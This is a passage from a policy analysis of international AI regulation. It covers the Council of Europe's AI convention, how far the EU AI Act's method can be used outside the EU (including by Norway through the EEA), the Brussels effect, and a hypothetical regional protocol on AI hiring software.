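Talks on an international AI treaty stalled at a meeting on 23–26 January 2024 over whether it should cover companies. According to Akin Gump's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies*, the United States, Canada, Israel, Japan and the United Kingdom threatened not to sign a treaty that applied to companies. They wanted it to cover only public bodies unless a government chose to add its private sector. The EU proposed that the treaty cover companies unless a government chose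 to exempt them. If a government did nothing, its companies would therefore be covered only under the EU's proposal.

Digital Watch's *EU challenges US-led bid to exclude private sector* reports that the European Commission argued an automatic exemption would weaken human rights protection and conflict with international law. But the Americans had a strong bargaining position. CADE's *Tensions rise in Strasbourg as International AI treaty faces US corporate exemption* notes that although the United States, Canada and Japan had no vote in the Council of Europe, the treaty would have had much less reach without their signatures.

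The Council of Europe (2024) opened its AI convention for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. Under Article 3, a country must apply the treaty to its public authorities and to private firms acting on their behalf. For all other private activity, it must "address risks and impacts" and declare whether it will do so by applying the treaty's principles and obligations to companies or by taking "other appropriate measures".

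Suppose Switzerland ratifies the convention and a Swiss city council uses the Estonian hiring program. Switzerland must then apply the convention to the council and to any recruitment firm that runs the program for it. If a Swiss bank uses the program to hire its own staff, Switzerland must address the risks but can decide how.

Three declarations, reproduced in the Dutch government's official record of the treaty, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, show how much freedom this choice gives the parties. Norway will apply the convention's principles and obligations to private companies. Ukraine has chosen other measures but does not specify them. The EU will apply the convention to companies through the AI Act, and other EU laws may also contribute.

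The EU's declaration is less demanding than it appears. The AI Act places few duties on most AI systems, and eight days before the EU ratified the convention, negotiators had agreed to postpone the Act's main rules for high-risk systems. Ratification therefore gives companies in the EU hardly any new duties, though it would make the existing ones harder for the EU to abandon altogether.

Ævarsdóttir called the different treatment of companies "a significant loophole", since private firms develop and use many AI systems. The report urged all member countries to apply the treaty fully to private firms. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) adds that the treaty's unclear wording makes the law less predictable. The treaty limits countries' choice somewhat, because no country may use that choice to escape its existing human rights obligations.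 For European countries, these obligations already include some duty to protect people from abuses by companies.

Civil society groups blamed the United States for weakening the text and for their exclusion from the drafting group. The January dispute supports the complaint about the text. But Stoyanova warns that confidentiality makes it hard to document any single government's influence. The direct rules for companies had also disappeared six months before the dispute became public.

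### National security and defence

Governments disagreed much less about security. A country does not have to apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, as long as those activities comply with international law and respect democratic institutions. The convention does not cover defence at all. The European Commission supported both exclusions because they matched those in the AI Act. As in the Act, the security exemption can cover private contractors as well as public agencies.

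The Parliamentary Assembly's report proposed a narrower rule, under which a government could have restricted the treaty only where "necessary" for security or defence, and so would have had to justify each restriction. The final text kept the negotiators' wording. Its reference to human rights law is still useful, but for European governments it mostly repeats their existing obligations.

### Oversight without a court of its own

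The convention leaves enforcement to the countries that join. Each must have at least one independent oversight body with adequate powers, expertise and resources. The Assembly's report called for the treaty to give these bodies explicit powers to investigate and to act on complaints, but the final article mentions neither.

The parties to the treaty will meet in a conference, which can make recommendations and help to settle disputes. Each country has to report to the conference within two years of joining and regularly after that. If two countries disagree about what the treaty means, they must negotiate or choose another peaceful method. No court has automatic power to decide, and the treaty does not provide for fines.

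People in Europe may still benefit indirectly. A Swiss applicant who lost in the national courts could complain to the European Court of Human Rights under the older European Convention on Human Rights. That court often consults other Council of Europe treaties when interpreting the convention, and Stoyanova expects the AI treaty to help develop human rights standards. People in Canada, Japan or the United States have no such route.

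The treaty is also difficult to change, because an amendment approved by the Committee of Ministers, which represents the member governments, takes effect only after every party has accepted it. But any country may offer stronger protection than the treaty requires, or leave the treaty at any time.

### Twenty-one signatures and one ratification

By 15 June 2026, when Albania signed, the convention had 21 signatories. Fifteen are European members of the organisation, five are countries from outside it (Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay), and the other is the EU. All five governments that had resisted including companies signed. No EU country signed separately, because the EU signed for all its members.

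A country must ratify the treaty, not just sign it, to be bound by its obligations. So far only the EU has ratified it. European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the European Parliament gave its consent by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions. The Council of Europe (2026) recorded the ratification on 15 May 2026.

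The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from member countries of the Council of Europe. The EU counts towards the five but not the three because it is not a member, so four more signatories must ratify, including at least three members. The convention then enters into force on the first day of the month after three months have passed. Even if all four ratified in December 2026, it could not apply before 1 April 2027.

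### Latin America and Africa

Latin American governments have issued regional declarations on AI, but no regional body can bind them to a common law. Five of them helped negotiate the Council of Europe's treaty, which would be binding. Of the five, only Uruguay has signed it, in September 2025. Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico and Peru can still sign without an invitation because they took part in the talks.

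The African Union has had a continental AI strategy since 2024. Its Malabo Convention, a treaty on cyber security and data protection, binds only the countries that ratify it, and governments have been slow to do so.

No African or Southeast Asian country took part in the Council of Europe's negotiations. These countries can join only after the treaty enters into force, and only by invitation. Every existing party must agree to the invitation, which is valid for five years. A country that joins from outside the organisation must also help pay for the monitoring.

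### The agreements compared

| Agreement | Who is bound | How governments decide | Who enforces | Can a court rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (in force; main high-risk rules from December 2027) | Governments and companies | Qualified majority in the Council, together with Parliament | National authorities and the AI Office | Yes, national courts and the Court of Justice |
| Council of Europe convention (not yet in force) | Governments that ratify | Each decides whether to join; amendments need every party's acceptance | National oversight bodies, with reports to the other parties | No court of its own; indirect influence through the European Court of Human Rights |
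| ASEAN's DEFA (in force from May 2027) | Governments | Consensus, with some projects open to smaller groups | National governments | No ASEAN court |
| ASEAN's AI guides (2024 and 2025) | No one | Consensus | No one | No |
| UNESCO recommendation (2021) | No one | Consensus | No one | No |

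## Which parts of the European method other regions could use

If the AI Act is a model for other groups of countries, they must be able to use its method without the EU's institutions. In Europe the method rests on five premises:

1. Member states gain enough from a single market to accept common rules.
2. A majority of governments can bind the rest.
3. Common rules apply directly in every country, and a court enforces them.
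4. A product-safety system already exists, with standards bodies, certifiers and inspectors.
5. A common executive has staff and money.

Neither ASEAN nor the African Union meets all five conditions. A region that doesn't meet one of them needs a substitute for it, and each substitute has drawbacks.

### Replacing what is missing

Roughly 60% of EU countries' goods exports go to other members, while trade within the region makes up a little over a fifth of the total in ASEAN and about 15% in Africa. Software crosses borders more easily than goods, so these figures may understate what AI companies would gain from common rules. Where the gain is small, governments can tie an AI rule to something they want more, as ASEAN did by putting AI into a digital trade agreement, but the AI rule may then get little attention.

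Governments that cannot outvote each other can use tacit acceptance. The International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, updates most technical rules in its main safety treaty this way. An amendment takes effect on a set date unless objections come from more than a third of the parties, or from parties whose fleets make up at least half of the world's merchant tonnage. This works well for updates, but governments must first agree on the treaty. They also negotiate without the pressure of a possible vote, which EU governments faced when they bargained over the AI Act.

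A region can adopt directly applicable laws without majority voting. OHADA, an organisation of 17 mostly French-speaking African states, adopts uniform acts on commercial law by unanimity. These acts apply directly and override conflicting national law, and a common court in Abidjan makes the final rulings on them. A region without such a court can ask each parliament to pass the common rule as national law. National courts may then interpret it differently, and people whose parliament never passed it cannot rely on it.

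A region with no product-safety system for software could accept certificates from abroad. It could also put the main duties on the employers and banks that use AI, because labour inspectors and bank supervisors exist almost everywhere. But this would leave out the check before sale, so inspectors would often discover a faulty hiring program only after it had rejected people.

A small secretariat with experts on loan from governments can do some of the Commission's work, such as organising meetings and publishing guidance, but it would struggle to investigate a large model developer or take a member government to court. Even the EFTA Surveillance Authority (2026), which supervises only Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, reports that its regulatory tasks are becoming more complex and require more expertise and resources.

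### What can travel and what cannot

| Part of the method | What another region needs | Main weakness without EU institutions |
|---|---|---|
| Shared definitions and risk categories | An agreed text | Authorities may interpret it differently |
| Common rules with national enforcers | A working authority in each country | Nobody steps in where an authority is weak |
| Board of regulators | A secretariat and regular meetings | It can only advise |
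| Listed national choices | A closed list in the text | Countries may go beyond the list |
| Staged dates | Guidance and tests before the duties begin | Late countries face little pressure |
| Planned revision | A review date and a way to adopt changes | One government may block the changes |

Definitions are the easiest part for other regions to adopt, since the Act's definition of AI largely follows the OECD's. Listing the choices left to each country is probably the most useful part politically, because it lets a government keep a power it will not give up, such as deciding whether to allow live face recognition, without holding up the rest of the agreement.

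A board is worth having even if it can only advise. Each American state decides for itself whether its courts use software that estimates an offender's risk of committing another crime. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) finds that leaving this decision to the states protects the country from a single point of failure. But no body monitors these tools across states, and the states do not share data on how well they perform.

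The Act's procedure for cross-border disputes is much harder for another region to copy. The region could adopt the same deadlines, but it would also need a body like the Commission, whose decision in a dispute between two authorities applies to everyone. The ban on extra national requirements is also hard to copy, because it needs a court that can set such requirements aside.

### Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein

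Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, which belong to the single market through the European Economic Area (EEA) agreement, are adopting the Act without a vote in the Council. They are an easy test of whether the European method can work outside the EU, because they trade heavily with the EU, already apply its product-safety law, and have their own supervisory authority and court.

The Act still does not apply in any of the three. It is not yet part of the EEA agreement, and Norway has set no final date for its own AI law, according to a Norwegian ministry's note of 12 November 2026 in Europalov's *KI-forordningen* (2026).

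An EU law reaches Norway in several steps. Officials from Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein first decide whether it concerns the single market and what they need to adapt. The EEA Joint Committee, which includes EU representatives, then adopts it by consensus, and its decisions bind both sides, as the European Commission explains. The Norwegian parliament has to consent to the AI Act because it requires new legislation and money. Finally, Norway must write the Act into national law, because EU regulations do not apply there automatically. In 2026 the EFTA Surveillance Authority formally accused Norway of failing to write a regulation on crypto-assets into its law.

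The AI Act started slowly in this procedure because the Commission did not originally mark its proposal as relevant to the EEA. The Council did so in December 2022, and a Norwegian working group reached the same conclusion in 2023. In an earlier note, in Europalov's *KI-forordningen om europeisk regelverk for kunstig intelligens*, a Norwegian ministry promised quick adoption to keep Norway in step with the EU and said that Norway cannot change the Act's text beyond the agreed adaptations. Police cooperation and border control are outside the EEA agreement, so the rules on police use of AI will probably not apply to Norway through that agreement, though Norway was still considering whether its separate Schengen arrangements cover them.

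The AI Office's role is the hardest part to adapt. Nav, Norway's welfare agency, points out that EU institutions cannot make decisions that bind people or companies in Norway. Financial law offers precedents for a solution. According to the European Commission, when the EEA took over the EU's crypto-asset law, it largely copied the existing division of work in financial services, where an EU agency prepares a decision and the EFTA Surveillance Authority adopts it. For another financial law, the Council of the EU agreed to wording that lets companies challenge such decisions in the EFTA Court. The issue has little practical effect for now, because Norway has few or no companies that provide general-purpose models.

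In 2025 Ský, the Icelandic computer society, expected the Act to be added to the EEA agreement by mid-2026, in *Gervigreind tæknibylting deus ex machina*. Norway planned to have its law in force by late summer 2026. Its government now hopes to present a bill in spring 2027, depending partly on the talks with the EU, according to Estep's *Nye EU-regler for KI, Norge og EØS henger ennå langt etter* (2026).

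The EU was also late and then amended the Act, so the lack of a vote does not explain all of this delay. *Europe's AI Delay Reaches Norway* (Teige, 2026) reports that Norway began consulting on the amendment on 30 October, three months after it took effect in the EU.

The EEA procedure usually works. The EEA Joint Committee (2026) incorporated 245 EU acts into the EEA Agreement between 1 January and 18 May 2026, and 595 were waiting in April. At that pace it could clear the backlog in about 11 months if the EU adopted nothing new. But a few contested acts wait for decades, such as a 2003 regulation on genetically modified food that is still unresolved.

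The three states have some influence without a vote. Norway sent the Commission its position on the original proposal, and according to the Future of Life Institute, all three attend the AI Board as observers. They can also refuse an act, but the EU may then suspend the related part of the agreement. They accept these terms, and pay €3.268 billion to 15 poorer EU countries for 2021–2028, because access to the market is worth it to them. A region without such a market could not expect its neighbours to do the same.

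The Act's rules have been easier to transfer than its enforcement. Norway considers the rules acceptable and cannot rewrite them. The adaptations it has identified mainly concern policing and who may give orders to a Norwegian company.

### The Brussels effect

Norwegian companies already have to follow the Act for AI systems used in the EU, as Estep notes. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named a wider pattern the "Brussels effect" in 2012. Companies may follow EU rules everywhere because one version of a product is cheaper than several. Other governments may then copy the rules, partly because their exporters already comply. Bradford sets five conditions for the first step:

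| Condition | Meaning | Does AI meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Large market | Leaving would cost companies too much | Yes, with about 450 million people |
| Regulatory capacity | Authorities can investigate and punish | Partly; the AI Office is small and many countries are late |
| Strict rules | EU rules demand more than others | Yes on paper, but the main high-risk rules do not apply yet |
| Inelastic targets | The regulated activity cannot move away | Mostly, since EU customers stay in the EU |
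| Indivisibility | Separate versions cost too much | Often for models, less for applications |

The condition that matters most here is indivisibility, meaning that a company can't easily make a separate version of its product for the EU. Training a large model twice is very expensive, so a developer that tests and documents a model for the EU has done most of the work for other markets. The maker of a hiring program, by contrast, can add a notice or turn off a feature for EU customers only.

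Companies may also stay away. Fritz and Giardini, who oversee a tracker of digital regulation, mention that Meta delayed AI tools in the EU and Apple held back its AI features there in 2024. But Apple blamed competition rules, not the AI Act, and both companies launched AI products in the EU in 2025.

The evidence that other regions can use the Act as a model for legislation is mixed. In December 2024, Brazil's Senate passed a bill that closely follows the Act, with banned uses and a high-risk category. South Korea's law, in force since January 2026, adapts the Act's approach. It regulates "high-impact" AI but has no comparable list of bans, and its maximum fine is 30 million won, less than €20,000. Canada's bill on high-impact systems lapsed in January 2025. Japan passed a law that promotes AI and has no penalties for companies, and the United States has no federal law comparable to the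 Act.

*Nye KI-regler* (Funderud, 2026) reports that California has banned employers from using AI to interpret workers' emotions. The EU had banned this in February 2025. The similarity suggests that California may have followed the EU, but its legislators could have reached the same rule independently.

Even countries with similar aims write different rules. Fritz and Giardini compared 11 comprehensive AI rulebooks, paragraph by paragraph, and coded 70 requirements that put the OECD's principles into practice. China devoted over 30% of its requirements to fairness, compared with 15% in the EU. Both required companies to avoid discrimination, but China also required content moderation, while the EU also required human oversight. The study compares rules, so it cannot show how many countries would have regulated AI without the EU's example.

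Outside ideas also influenced the EU, as with the OECD's definition of AI. Briganti Dini considers market power the EU's only practical way to shape AI abroad, because the EU depends almost entirely on American and Chinese technology. So far, market power has spread the idea of risk categories better than the duties attached to them. The EU is also looking beyond market power. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported in November 2026 that Brussels was considering a global AI deal after the American midterm elections.

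### Alternatives to a single rulebook

Fritz and Giardini consider a universal AI rulebook neither realistic nor desirable. They prefer interoperability, meaning building connections between different national rules. Singapore and the United States, for example, have published a comparison of their voluntary AI frameworks, so a company can see where work done for one also serves the other.

Mutual recognition goes further, with each country admitting products that another has approved. Australia and New Zealand have used it for most goods since 1998. It needs little common administration, but the countries have to place a lot of trust in each other's checks, because if one approves hiring programs carelessly, the others have to admit them too.

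Model laws require less trust. The UN's commission on international trade law, UNCITRAL, promotes them as texts that parliaments can adopt and change. More than 80 countries have laws based on or influenced by its 1996 model law on electronic commerce. A model law on AI would save small parliaments much of the drafting, but the national versions would become less alike as countries amended them.

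Trade unions often favour minimum standards. The International Labour Organization sets such standards, and its constitution preserves national laws that are more favourable to workers. As with minimum harmonisation in the EU, the cost falls on companies that sell in several countries.

Opt-in protocols let willing governments start without the rest, and some projects under ASEAN's digital agreement will work this way. Governments can form these groups quickly if members have to commit to little. Teraz.sk's *Nórsko žiada EÚ, aby sa sústredila na konkrétne výsledky v oblasti AI* (2026) reports that about 30 countries, including Norway, Canada, South Africa and several EU members, signed a call for AI safety measures. A protocol with binding duties would probably attract fewer countries.

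### Ten states and a rule on hiring

Suppose ten neighbouring states with a combined 150 million people want a common rule on AI in hiring. They decide by consensus and share a secretariat of 12 people, but they have no common court. All ten have labour inspectors, and three have an authority that can test software. The largest state, with 60 million people, wants strict rules. One of the smallest states is home to most of the region's software companies and fears the cost.

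They could combine the portable parts of the European method with an opt-in protocol:

1. **Scope:** The protocol uses the OECD's definition of AI and covers one high-risk use, software that ranks, filters or rejects job applicants.
2. **Duties:** Providers test their programs for errors and for differences between groups. Employers tell applicants that they use such software.
3. **National choices:** States may not add to the providers' test, but they may require a person to review rejections and decide whether to fine public employers.
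4. **Enforcement:** Labour inspectors handle complaints. The three software authorities carry out checks for all members, which share the cost.
5. **Board:** The members' regulators choose the test method by a two-thirds majority. An authority that departs from it must publish its reasons.
6. **Dates:** Employers' duties begin after one year, and providers' duties 18 months after the board has chosen the test.
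7. **Revision:** Members review the protocol after four years. Technical changes take effect after six months unless a third of the members object.

The other states can start a protocol without the small software state, which could block a treaty that needed all ten. Suppose a separate test costs a provider €30,000 per country, or €300,000 in all ten. If every state joins, the provider pays €30,000. If seven join, it pays €120,000 for the common test and three national ones, which is still two-thirds of the saving it would get if all ten joined. But if two of the seven each require another test because they interpret the common one differently, the total rises to €180,000.

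The state that stays out would gain less than it might expect, because of a small-scale Brussels effect. Its companies would still have to pass the test to sell to the seven members, and few would give up the largest state's market.

None of the ten states could easily examine the language model inside a hiring program. If the provider also sells in the EU, the states could ask for the documentation that the model's developer has to supply under the AI Act. This would take them very little work, but they would depend on the AI Office to check that the documents were accurate.

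The protocol would most likely fail when a case crossed a border. Suppose the largest state's inspectors find that typing errors change the program's decisions far more often for older applicants than for others, and ban it. In the EU, the Commission could settle any dispute over the ban, but under the protocol another member could publish a short explanation and leave the program on sale.

The members could agree that a ban spreads automatically unless another authority runs its own test within three months and publishes the results. This would make objecting more work but would still rely on that authority's good faith. Letting applicants sue in national courts would help where inspectors did nothing. However, the courts of seven countries would then interpret the same test, with no common court to settle their differences.
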